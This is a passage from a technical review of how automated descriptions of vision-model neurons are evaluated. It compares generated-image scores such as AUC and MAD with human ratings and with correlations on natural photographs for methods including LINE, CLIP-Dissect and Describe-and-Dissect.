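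The second ranking fits this explanation. CLIP-Dissect's overall lead over INVERT is 0.02 in AUC, or about two standard errors, and 0.93 in MAD, or more than seven standard errors. But broad labels could have the same effect. Images of many different white goods might all activate a neuron moderately, while few activate it strongly.

LINE's advantage is much more direct. Its search maximises a quantity that ranks a neuron's descriptions in the same order as MAD, and it normally uses the same image generator as CoSy. The two differ mainly in the wording of the prompt and the number of images.

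Two variants of LINE help show how much this matters. One searches with FLUX.1, and the other stops at its best starting label.

| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 |
| LINE, best starting label | 0.90 | 3.01 |
| LINE, search with FLUX.1 | 0.93 | 3.41 |
| LINE, search with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 |

LINE leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.11 in AUC and 0.97 in MAD. Switching the search to FLUX.1 reduces the AUC lead by 0.02 and the MAD lead by 0.30, so about a fifth of the first and a third of the second seem to depend on using the same generator for the search and the test. With FLUX.1, LINE still has a higher AUC than its rivals on all six models. But on the Places365 ResNet-18, its AUC lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks to 0.01 (0.90 against 0.89), and its MAD is lower (3.51 against 3.63).

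This comparison may underestimate the advantage, because FLUX.1 and SDXL images are similar in some ways. For instance, both models tend to put one clean example of the object in the middle of the frame. A description that benefits from this in the search would benefit again in the test. Even the variant without a search chooses among its ten labels by their activations on SDXL images.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, another method that tests its own descriptions on generated images. SIEVE groups a neuron's most strongly activating images by similarity and uses CLIP to propose words for each group. It then uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from each proposal and removes proposals whose images activate the neuron too rarely.

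Ji and colleagues score descriptions by activation rate, roughly the share of generated images that activate the neuron strongly. This follows the same idea as CoSy's AUC and MAD but is a different measure. They report it for the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. For the output layer, they report how similar the descriptions are to the correct class names, using vectors from a text model.

| Method | Activation rate, hidden neurons | Similarity to the correct name, output neurons |
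|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% | 0.326 |
| MILAN | 46.1% | 0.309 |
| FALCON | 46.3% | 0.219 |
| WWW | 50.2% | 0.446 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.5% | 0.437 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% | 0.446 |
| SIEVE | 86.3% | 0.455 |

(WWW is another method based on CLIP. The figures for WWW, CLIP-Dissect and SIEVE are for a shared list of 3,000 common words.)

The older methods rank in broadly the same order as in the two CoSy rankings. CLIP-Dissect is ahead of Describe-and-Dissect, and MILAN and FALCON are near the bottom. This agreement doesn't show why MILAN scores low, because the activation rate also depends on how a text-to-image model draws MILAN's phrases.

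SIEVE's activation rate is about 1.5 times that of CLIP-Dissect, but on output neurons its descriptions are hardly any closer to the correct names than CLIP-Dissect's. These results come from different layers, so SIEVE could be much better on hidden neurons and only slightly better on output neurons. But the same pattern would also appear if much of SIEVE's lead came from removing the descriptions that would have lowered its score.

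SIEVE also skips neurons whose strongest activations don't stand out from their usual ones, so the comparison is fair only if the other methods' averages cover the same neurons. SIEVE also crops its probing images to the most active region, so a method can use crops and still avoid low scores, at least if it can discard the bad descriptions that result.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses the AUC in a way that avoids most of this problem. Its labelling method compares photographs that strongly activate a neuron with similar photographs that leave it inactive, and uses CLIP to choose a label. It uses generated images only afterwards, to test the labels. The paper reports that the contrast with inactive photographs makes labels more faithful and more specific than those of earlier methods. It also reports mean activation on generated images, divided by the neuron's highest activation on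 any probing image so that neurons with large activations don't dominate the average.

A search that optimises a score succeeds when it finds the thing whose images activate a neuron most, but that thing can be a poor description of the neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on features that a classifier uses to recognise particular classes. For one of the daisy features, DEXTER returned "flower" and LINE returned "sulphur-crested cockatoo". The cockatoo is white with a yellow crest, so the neuron may respond to white and yellow together. If so, the bird is a real clue to what the neuron does, but the label would mislead anyone who took it literally.

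### Individual neurons behind the averages

The example figures in the LINE paper give each method's description and its AUC for dozens of neurons, and in some of them a small difference in AUC means little. For one neuron in the last block of the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE's "ptarmigan" and INVERT's "bird of prey" both have an AUC of 0.99, and CLIP-Dissect's "juvenile" has 0.95. The two best labels don't overlap, since a ptarmigan is a kind of grouse, not a bird of prey. LINE's scoreboard suggests that the neuron may simply respond to birds. Images generated from "bird" had a mean activation of 2.80, compared with 2.91 for "ptarmigan", and with five images each, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. "Bird" would also explain why all three labels score well, since SDXL may often draw a young bird for "juvenile".

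A second example shows that methods can agree on a label that still fails the test. For one neuron in the Places365 ResNet-18, LINE returned "swim suit", INVERT returned "swimsuit" and CLIP-Dissect returned "swimwear". The images in LINE's search activated the neuron at 5.52 on average, about twice the level that only 1% of photographs exceed. But the three labels' CoSy AUCs were 0.42, 0.50 and 0.29, respectively.

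The prompts may explain the contradiction. LINE's prompt adds camera angles and lighting, such as "wide angle shot" and "natural sunlight", which might lead SDXL to draw people at a beach or a pool. CoSy's simpler prompt might produce only the garment. Since the neuron belongs to a scene classifier, it may respond to the beach or the pool and not to the clothes. All three labels would then be wrong in the same way, and CoSy's rejection of them would be correct. But the neuron might also respond to swimwear when people are wearing it, in which case the labels are nearly right and CoSy's prompt is the problem. Scoring "swimming pool", "beach" and "person in a swimsuit" with both prompts would take 300 images and would probably show which explanation is correct.

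## How the rankings compare with human judgement

In a crowdsourced study, people preferred Describe-and-Dissect to CLIP-Dissect by a wide margin, even though the two methods score about equally on generated images. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) report the study in *Describe-and-Dissect*, their paper on the method of the same name.

### The crowdsourced study

Bai and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They picked random neurons from the end of each of the four main blocks, 200 per block in ResNet-50 and 50 per block in ResNet-18. For each neuron, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the ten probing images with the highest average-pooled activation and four descriptions, one each from Network Dissection, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. In one example, the descriptions were "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects"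 and "monochrome patterns". The workers rated how accurately each description fit most of the ten images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then picked the best of the four.

Three workers judged each neuron, which gave 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 600 for ResNet-18. Bai and colleagues discarded a response if the worker rated another description higher than the one they picked as best. This removed 27% of the responses for ResNet-50 and 26% for ResNet-18. The table shows the remaining responses averaged over the four blocks.

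| Method | ResNet-50, rating | ResNet-50, picked as best | ResNet-18, rating | ResNet-18, picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.7% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.15 | 54.6% |

Describe-and-Dissect came first on both measures in all eight blocks. The two measures aren't independent evidence, though, because the discarding rule ensures that they agree within each response.

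The rule also lets some careless answers through. A worker who clicked at random would pass the check 36% of the time, and one who gave all four descriptions the same rating would always pass. If every discarded response came from random clicking, about a fifth of the remaining responses would also be random. These would pull the ratings towards 3 and the picks towards 25%, so the true preference for Describe-and-Dissect could be stronger than the table shows.

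More seriously, the study had no random descriptions for comparison. CoSy's AUC has a chance level of 0.5, but nobody knows how these workers would have rated a description of some other neuron. The average ratings for MILAN and Network Dissection are just above the midpoint of the scale, which might be good or might be no better than a random description would get.

### Two tests of the same layer

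The rankings on generated images use neurons from a late layer, so it is fairer to compare them with the ratings for the last block than with the averages over four blocks. In a ResNet, average-pooling the last block's activation maps produces the last hidden layer, so an average-pooled channel in that block has the same activation as the matching neuron in the last hidden layer for every image. Two neurons of the Places365 ResNet-50 show this in the example figures by Zaigrajew and colleagues, where they happen to appear under both layers with matching activations.

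If both groups used the same published weights, their neurons are random samples from the same layer. In the last block of ResNet-50, workers rated Describe-and-Dissect 4.21 and CLIP-Dissect 3.82, and picked Describe-and-Dissect as best 50% of the time and CLIP-Dissect 26%. On generated images, Describe-and-Dissect had a slightly lower AUC than CLIP-Dissect, 0.85 against 0.87. For ResNet-18, workers rated Describe-and-Dissect 4.10 and CLIP-Dissect 3.77, while their AUCs were 0.85 and 0.89.

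The AUC differences could be due to chance, as they are less than one standard error for ResNet-50 and less than two for ResNet-18. The rating differences are clearer, at more than five standard errors for ResNet-50 and about two and a half for ResNet-18 (somewhat less if the three workers who judged each neuron tended to agree).

Chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the tests either. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect leads in the ratings by almost 0.4 standard deviations. A lead of the same relative size in AUC would be about 0.07, and the observed difference of −0.02 is about three standard errors below that. Ji and colleagues also used generated images, and their activation rates put CLIP-Dissect ahead of Describe-and-Dissect in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 too.

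The two tests also give different results for early layers. CoSy's scores are lower in layers closer to the input for every method Kopf and colleagues tested, and Zaigrajew and colleagues report that Describe-and-Dissect consistently underperforms in the lower layers of five models. Human ratings show no such general decline. In ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect's average rating was 4.16 in the first block and 4.21 in the last, while Network Dissection's was higher in the first block (3.41) than in the last (2.97). This fits the suggestion that CoSy's scores drop in early layers partly because simple patterns are common in the control images. But the top ten images for an early neuron may also be unusually easy to describe, for instance if all ten are blue.

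These figures don't show whether the individual descriptions that people rate highly also score well on generated images. Researchers could test this by running CoSy on the descriptions that the workers rated and correlating its scores with their ratings. The last block of ResNet-50 has 200 rated neurons with four descriptions each, so scoring them would take about 53 hours at the speed Kopf and colleagues report. The comparison could also show which kinds of description score well on one test but poorly on the other.

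### What ten images can show

Each worker saw ten images, less than 0.02% of the probing images. Kopf and colleagues object to such studies because the images shown may not represent a neuron's overall behaviour.

The objection is easier to assess with two conditional probabilities. Let $H$ mean that an image strongly activates the neuron, and $D$ that the image fits the description. Workers see images for which $H$ is true and judge how many fit the description, so their ratings depend on $P(D \mid H)$. Generate-and-score starts from images that should fit the description and measures how strongly they activate the neuron, which is closer to $P(H \mid D)$. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

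$$P(H \mid D) = P(D \mid H)\,\frac{P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

The neuron that responds to grass only when an animal is nearby might be strongly active on 0.1% of photographs, all of which show grass, while 10% of all photographs show grass. Then $P(D \mid H)$ is 1, and a worker would be right to give "grass" a 5. But $P(H \mid D)$ is 0.01, so 99 out of 100 photographs of grass would not activate the neuron strongly. Kopf and colleagues are right about cases like this, and showing workers more of the top images wouldn't help, because they would all contain grass.

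The same equation shows that generated images can fail to expose a label that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all birds, and one in fifty bird photographs shows a ptarmigan. Generated images of ptarmigans would activate the neuron as strongly as images of any other bird, so "ptarmigan" would get a high AUC. A worker shown ten of the bird photographs would have an 82% chance of seeing no ptarmigans, and would then reject the label at once.

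One of Bai and colleagues' examples suggests how this could favour CLIP-Dissect on generated images. For a neuron in the first block of ResNet-50, probed with small photographs from CIFAR-100, Describe-and-Dissect returned "blue-themed oceanic scenes", CLIP-Dissect returned "shark" and Network Dissection returned "snowy mountain". The neuron may simply respond to blue. If so, most of its top images would contain no shark, and people would rate "shark" poorly. But a text-to-image model would usually draw the shark in blue water, so the label could still get a high AUC.

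By contrast, a method that writes broad but accurate summaries of the top images would do better with people than with CoSy, which is the pattern in the data. If a neuron's ten top images show perched birds and squirrels, workers would agree with a broad description such as Describe-and-Dissect's "various perched creatures". But that description would do worse on generated images if the neuron responds only to some of those creatures, or only to the branches they sit on.

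Workers also put MILAN below CLIP-Dissect in all eight blocks. They can judge a description even when SDXL renders it badly, so their ranking makes it less likely that bad images are the whole reason for MILAN's low CoSy scores.

The study's design may have put MILAN at a disadvantage. MILAN's descriptions refer to particular regions of an image, but the workers saw images without those regions highlighted. They would have had trouble judging a description such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" without knowing which boundaries mattered. Bai and colleagues also note that choosing the top images by max pooling instead of average pooling would probably have suited MILAN better. They advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

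### The home advantage of Describe-and-Dissect

Describe-and-Dissect has an advantage with human raters, similar to LINE's advantage under CoSy, because its way of labelling neurons is almost the same as the raters' task. It labels a neuron by summarising captions of the neuron's top images, and the raters judged whether each label described most of that neuron's top images.

CLIP-Dissect can only describe a neuron with a single word from a list. The word that best matches the neuron's activations, such as "shark", can still describe few of the ten images that activate it most. Describe-and-Dissect can use a phrase instead, such as "blue-themed oceanic scenes".

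Most of Describe-and-Dissect's lead with raters probably comes from its captions and summaries. It led CLIP-Dissect by 0.48 points in the crowdsourced study on ResNet-50. In a separate comparison with and without the selection step, using generated images to choose among the candidate descriptions raised the average rating by only 0.13 points.

Bai and colleagues accept that ratings based on top images ignore the rest of a neuron's behaviour, and say they know of no good solution. But one of their own arguments supports Kopf and colleagues. They defend using generated images, which may look unlike anything in the training data, by arguing that a neuron described as "car" should activate on all kinds of cars, and that if it doesn't, a more specific description would be better. By that standard, the description "car" has to be tested on cars that the neuron might ignore, and those never appear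 among its top ten images.

A better study could show workers images that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. FALCON's human study already included weakly activating images alongside strongly activating ones, which would help if some of the weak ones happened to fit the description. Searching the photographs for such images would be more reliable. For "grass", workers would see ten photographs of grass with animals that activate the neuron and ten of empty lawns that don't, and they could then correct the label themselves.

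### One word for every neuron

Another way to use human judgement is to measure how close each method's descriptions come to ones written by people. Bai and colleagues tried this with MILANNOTATIONS, which has three human descriptions for each neuron and which Hernandez and colleagues used to train MILAN. They found that giving every neuron the description "depictions" scored better on average than any of the methods.

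The comparison used 103 random neurons from the four main blocks of a ResNet-152. To avoid neurons on which the annotators completely disagreed, it included only those for which two of the three human descriptions had a CLIP text similarity above 0.81. Three measures compare each method's description with the human ones. Two are cosine similarities between text vectors, one from CLIP and one from a language model called mpnet. The third, BERTScore, matches the individual words of two texts by their vectors. The last row of the table compares the human descriptions of the same neuron with each other.

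| Description | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Human descriptions of the same neuron | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

"Depictions" has the highest average of the four automatic descriptions on all three measures. Describe-and-Dissect beats it only in the last block, on CLIP similarity and BERTScore. On mpnet similarity and BERTScore, "depictions" is closer to the human descriptions than they are to each other. The measures also rank the real methods differently, with Describe-and-Dissect first on two measures and last on the third.

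Bai and colleagues argue that people described the same neuron in such different ways that the text closest to all their annotations is as generic as possible. They also suspect that training on these annotations made MILAN's descriptions so generic. This would explain why MILAN does poorly both with human raters and when scored with generated images.

The problem could lie just as much in the text measures. Two people might describe a neuron for polka dots as "white spots" and "patterned cloth", and both would be partly right, but a text model compares only their words, not the pictures they both saw. Researchers could easily check how much of the problem comes from the measures and the annotations together by comparing each human description with descriptions of other, randomly chosen neurons. If those were as similar as two descriptions of the same neuron, the measure would be picking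 up nothing specific to the neuron and could not be used to rank methods.

In either case, a description's similarity to these texts is not good evidence that it is correct. More careful annotators would write more consistent texts, but they would still describe only a neuron's top images.

Generate-and-score should handle the description "depictions" much better. SDXL would draw 50 arbitrary images, which would be the same for every neuron. They might activate a few neurons strongly, but the average AUC over many neurons should be close to chance, as it was for random class names. Human raters might be more lenient, because every photograph is a depiction of something.

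### How human descriptions score on generated images

Human descriptions can also be scored using images generated from them. When Rott Shaham and colleagues did this for artificial neurons, human experts' descriptions scored about as well as MAIA's and better than MILAN's. So descriptions written by people can score well, at least when the people are experts and the neurons respond to things that are easy to name.

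That test penalised abstract wording less than CoSy does, because GPT-4 turned each description into several concrete image prompts, while CoSy gives the description to SDXL almost unchanged. The artificial neurons were also built from short text targets, so a text-to-image model could always attempt to draw a correct description.

Running CoSy on the human texts in MILANNOTATIONS would show how well ordinary annotators' descriptions of real neurons score. Testing three descriptions for each of 100 neurons would take 15,000 images and about 20 hours. If the human descriptions scored much higher than MILAN's, the main problem would be that MILAN imitates them poorly. If they scored just as low, either the annotators described the neurons badly or SDXL can't illustrate the kind of phrase people write when looking at a neuron's top images.

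## How the scores compare with tests on natural photographs

A description can pass generate-and-score even if it does not fit many of the images that activate the neuron. A large set of natural photographs can reveal this because it includes images that activate the neuron but were not chosen to fit the description.

### Poodles, dogs and animals

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on any image with a dog and 0 on every other image, and 12% of the control images show dogs. Every image generated from "dog" then produces a higher activation than the 88% of controls without dogs and ties with the rest. CoSy's formula gives no credit for ties, so the AUC is 0.88. Images generated from "poodle" all show dogs too, so "poodle" gets the same score. If only half of the images generated from "animal" show dogs, "animal" gets 0.44.

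The table lists these scores beside four measures on labelled photographs, assuming that 1% of the photographs show poodles and 24% show animals. Precision is the share of photographs fitting the description that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of activating photographs that fit the description. IoU is the number of photographs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

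| Description | AUC | MAD | Precision | Recall | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 0.88 | 2.71 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| dog | 0.88 | 2.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

AUC and MAD follow precision. "Animal" scores lower because it is too broad, but "poodle" gets full marks even though it misses eleven out of twelve activating photographs. When ties count as half a win, "poodle" and "dog" still have equal AUCs, now 0.94, and the AUC for "animal" becomes 0.69.

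Even the penalty for "animal" depends on the text-to-image model. If SDXL drew a dog every time, "animal" would get 0.88 as well.

A neuron that responds to two unrelated things raises the same problem. Suppose its activation is 1 on cats and on trains, each of which appears in 6% of the photographs. "Cat", "train" and a correct description that names both all get an AUC of 0.88 if SDXL draws at least one of the two in every image. On the photographs, "cat" has a recall of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.68, while the full description gets 1 on both measures.

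Human raters would probably notice the trains among the top ten images in this case. But if the neuron had an activation of 2 on trains and 1 on cats, the top images would all show trains, and a search that maximises activation would also return "train". Human ratings and tests with generated images would then both support a description that leaves out half of the photographs the neuron responds to.

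### Missing labels and extra labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng put almost all published tests of descriptions into one notation. One list, $a$, holds the neuron's activation on each image. A second list, $c$, holds a number for how well the description fits each image. A metric computes a score from the two lists. In CoSy, $c$ is 1 for the generated images and 0 for the controls. In other tests, $c$ comes from class labels, human raters or a model that judges the images.

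They use this notation to compare 18 metrics on the same neurons. They call CoSy's AUC "Inverse AUC" and count ties as half a win. The metric they call "AUC" splits the images by whether the neuron is active and compares how well the description fits each group. Their MAD is the difference between two means, without CoSy's division by the standard deviation.

They give each metric two tests. Both start with labelled photographs and a neuron whose correct concept they know or can estimate:

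- The missing labels test deletes each correct label with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as one that fits only half of the dogs.
- The extra labels test adds wrong labels to random photographs until about twice as many have the label. This imitates a description that is too broad.

The score should fall in each case. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and count the neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if the score falls by that much for over 90% of neurons in both tests.

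The tests cover eight groups of real neurons, six from vision models and two from language models, as well as idealised neurons that are active exactly when the concept is present. The table gives the share of neurons whose score falls, first for real neurons and then for idealised ones.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% / 100% | 0% / 0% | Fails |
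| Precision | 45.7% / 0% | 99.8% / 100% | Fails |
| CoSy's AUC | 52.8% / 60% | 100% / 100% | Fails |
| MAD | 59.8% / 60% | 99.3% / 100% | Fails |
| IoU | 93.6% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% / 100% | 99.5% / 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | Passes |

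(F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.)

Only these five metrics pass. AUC and MAD both fail the missing labels test, so they favour descriptions that are too narrow.

The reason is that most concepts are rare. Take an idealised neuron that is active on a share $\gamma$ of the photographs. After half of the labels disappear, the photographs that lost them make up $\gamma/(2-\gamma)$ of the unlabelled group. Each labelled photograph now ties with these, so the AUC falls by

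$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}.$$

If a tenth of the photographs activate the neuron, the AUC falls by 0.026. If the neuron responds to only one ImageNet class, which covers a thousandth of the photographs, the AUC falls by 0.00025. With 50 generated images, sampling error would hide a change that small. In the extra labels test, by contrast, the AUC falls by 0.25 no matter how rare the concept is, because half of the labelled photographs no longer activate the neuron.

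AUC does worse on most models than its averages for real neurons suggest. Two of the eight groups use bird photographs with labels such as wing colour, and each label applies to at least 5% of the images. AUC falls for every neuron in those two groups, compared with an average of 37% of neurons in the other six.

IoU falls in the missing labels test for only 57% of the output neurons of a Places365 ResNet-18, while correlation falls for 99%. IoU also has an advantage on hidden neurons, because Oikarinen, Yan and Weng define the correct label there as the one with the highest IoU, so almost any change to that label will lower its IoU. Correlation is therefore the best supported of the five metrics. Cosine similarity does nearly as well, but adding a constant of 1 to every activation ruins its results on a set of bird concepts, even though the constant is unrelated to what a neuron detects.

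Random deletions only crudely imitate a narrow description, because poodles, for example, are not a random sample of dogs. The paper therefore repeats the test with real categories and reaches the same conclusion as with random deletions and additions. For 400 artificial neurons in ViT-B/16 that respond to broad categories, it replaces the correct category with its largest subcategory. AUC falls for 54% of these neurons and MAD for 52%, compared with 92% for IoU and 100% for correlation. When the correct class of an ordinary output neuron is replaced with a broader category, AUC falls for 96% of neurons and MAD for all of them.

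### When the wrong answers include near misses

Another experiment in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* helps explain why CoSy's test with random class names gave correct names much higher scores than wrong ones, despite these failures. The researchers score every description in a list on every neuron in a group, then use AUPRC to measure how well the correct pairs rank above the wrong ones. AUPRC reaches 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every wrong pair.

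The next table gives results for the output layer of ViT-B/16, with $c$ taken from ImageNet's labels. The last column also includes about 400 neurons that respond to broader categories, along with the names of those categories.

| Metric | 1,000 classes | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.9998 | 0.94 |
| IoU or F1 | 0.9989 | 0.88 |
| CoSy's AUC | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| MAD | 0.9994 | 0.19 |

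MAD is almost perfect when every neuron and every name refers to a single class, but close to useless once broader categories are included. This is probably because many narrow names score well on each neuron for a broader category. On a neuron for dogs, "poodle" and the names of all the other breeds get nearly as high a MAD as "dog" does. Differences in scale between neurons may also contribute, because this version of MAD isn't divided by the standard deviation.

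A test with single-class neurons and random class names would not reveal this problem. Hidden neurons don't necessarily follow the boundaries of ImageNet's classes, so they may be closer to the last column.

### How much of this applies to generated images

All of these experiments use natural images or text with labels, rather than pictures generated from a description. Whether the results apply to CoSy therefore depends on why the metrics fail.

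The failure on narrow descriptions should also occur with generated images, because AUC and MAD measure only how strongly the images that fit a description activate the neuron. For a neuron that responds to dogs, the description "poodle" can score well whether the poodles are generated or photographed. A real subcategory can even score higher than the correct description if it contains the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

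The success on broad descriptions is less certain to carry over. The extra labels test adds random photographs, most of which leave the neuron inactive, but a text-to-image model might not draw everything a broad description covers. Fifty close-ups of "animal" might show mostly dogs and cats, and a neuron for furry faces would respond to nearly all of them.

Replacing AUC with a metric that passes both tests would not fix CoSy, because the fault is partly in its list $c$, which marks controls as 0 even when they show the described thing. For the neuron that responds to dogs, 6,000 of the 50,000 controls show dogs. With 50 generated images, "dog" and "poodle" would both have an IoU of $50/(50+6000)$, or about 0.008. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng make the general point that labels taken from prompts are always incomplete, so generate-and-score has to use metrics that ignore missing labels, and those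 metrics can't detect a narrow description.

They suggest two solutions. One is to have another model judge how well the description fits every image, including the controls. The other is to measure both precision on generated images and recall on photographs that activate the neuron. Human raters already measure something close to recall when they judge a neuron's top images. For the neuron that responds to dogs, "poodle" would score well on precision but badly on recall, "animal" would do the reverse, and only "dog" would score well on both.

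The harmonic mean of recall and CoSy's AUC ranks pairs with an AUPRC of 0.89 when the labels are ImageNet's own, but only 0.008 when a model supplies them. The harmonic mean of precision and balanced accuracy (the average accuracy on active and inactive images) is less sensitive to the source of the labels, with AUPRCs of 0.87 and 0.71 respectively.

### LINE's descriptions on photographs

Zaigrajew and colleagues added a test of the first kind to their comparison of labelling methods. They give two reasons: AUC and MAD fail one of the checks above, and LINE might benefit because, like CoSy, it uses a text-to-image model.

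Their test uses SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, measures how well a text fits an image. SigLIP scores the description against every photograph in the ImageNet or Places365 validation set, and the test computes the Pearson correlation between these scores and the neuron's activations. A correlation of 1 means the activation rises linearly with the score, and unrelated values give a correlation of about 0. Zaigrajew and colleagues report the correlations in units of 0.1, which the table below converts back to the usual scale. The neurons are the same 100 per model for which LINE had the highest AUC throughout.

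| Model | Training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
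| All | | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

LINE ranks first overall and first or second on every model. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that its lead under CoSy is not an artefact of generated images, and that its descriptions fit the full range of a neuron's activations. The table partly supports the first conclusion, because LINE beats CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on every model in a test that doesn't use a generator.

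The second conclusion is too strong. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE has an average AUC of 0.97 but an average correlation of 0.08. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

LINE's overall lead over Describe-and-Dissect also comes from the two transformers, where a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect. On the four convolutional models, the two methods tie, with averages of 0.058 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.056 for LINE. Under CoSy, their average AUCs on the same models were 0.83 and 0.95, respectively.

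The order of Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect also reverses on the photographs. CLIP-Dissect had the higher average AUC on the convolutional models with generated images. With photographs, its correlation on those models is only 0.032, which is 0.026 lower than Describe-and-Dissect's, a gap of about seven standard errors. Human raters also preferred Describe-and-Dissect. The ratings are based on top images and the correlations on SigLIP similarities. These are quite different kinds of evidence, so their agreement makes it more likely that generated images undervalue the broader phrases that Describe-and-Dissect tends to write.

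Describe-and-Dissect does best on the two Places365 models. Its lead over LINE is 2.7 standard errors on the ResNet-50 and 1.6 on the ResNet-18. This may be because captions of a scene model's top images can mention scenes such as kitchens and harbours, while LINE's starting labels include few scenes.

Overlapping data could also partly explain LINE's lead on ImageNet models. The correlation test for these models seems to use the same photographs from which LINE chose its starting labels. For Places365 models, the test uses different photographs, and LINE loses its lead. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng advise against using the same images to write and test a description. The effect may be small because LINE averages over 50 photographs per class, which limits the influence of chance. Running the test on new photographs would settle the question.

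### Why a high AUC can go with a low correlation

Part of the gap comes from the measures themselves, because a correlation over a whole validation set is low for any rare concept. Suppose a description is exactly right. Both the activation and the SigLIP similarity are $h$ standard deviations higher on photographs that show the concept, and they vary independently of each other otherwise. If a share $p$ of the photographs show the concept, the correlation is

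$$r = \frac{p(1-p)h^2}{1+p(1-p)h^2}.$$

The table uses $h = 5$, which is close to LINE's average MAD on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The AUCs assume that activations follow bell curves and that generated images activate the neuron as much as photographs of the concept do.

| Share of photographs with the concept | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.69 |

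A correct description of a rare concept can therefore have a correlation of only 0.02. As the concept becomes more common, the AUC falls slightly and the correlation rises steeply. This may be one reason Zaigrajew and colleagues find that, across neurons, AUC and MAD are only weakly related to the correlation. The correlation is more useful for comparing descriptions of the same neuron, because the neuron's activations stay the same.

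Narrow descriptions lower the correlation further. If the neuron responds to something in 1% of photographs and the description covers only a tenth of it, the correlation drops from 0.20 to 0.02 while the AUC stays at 0.995. A correlation of 0.08 could therefore come from a perfect description of something rare or a narrow description of something common.

Longer descriptions help distinguish these possibilities. Zaigrajew and colleagues joined the three highest-scoring entries on LINE's scoreboard into one description. The table gives averages over all six models, with INVERT's results for comparison.

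| Description | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE, best starting label | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| LINE, full search | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, top three entries joined | 0.96 | 0.072 |
| INVERT, one label | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, up to three labels | 0.88 | 0.051 |

Joining three entries raises LINE's correlation by half but its AUC by only 0.01. On DINOv3, the correlation rises from 0.032 to 0.047, while the AUC falls from 0.94 to 0.92. One possible explanation is that LINE's single labels tend to cover only part of what a neuron responds to. SigLIP might also respond better to longer texts in general. A fair control would join LINE's best label to two labels from other neurons. If the correlation still rose, the extra length would be responsible.

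In the same table, ten rounds of search and a summary raise the AUC on photographs by only 0.05 and the correlation by only 0.002. On three of the six models, the best starting label has a higher correlation than the final description. With FLUX.1 as the generator, the overall correlation is 0.046, so the choice of generator also makes little difference here. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the weak gain to their scoring function, which they designed to agree with CoSy, and suggest that a search aimed at metrics such as correlation might be more useful in practice.

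SigLIP's errors also lower the correlation. In the pair-ranking experiment on ViT-B/16's 1,000 classes, replacing ImageNet's labels with SigLIP's similarities lowered the result for correlation only from 0.9998 to 0.97. With the broader categories included, the same change lowered it from 0.94 to 0.70. SigLIP seems accurate on single classes but less so on broader categories, which would put correct broad descriptions at a disadvantage. If so, the test may even understate the case for Describe-and-Dissect.

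### Four measures on the same descriptions

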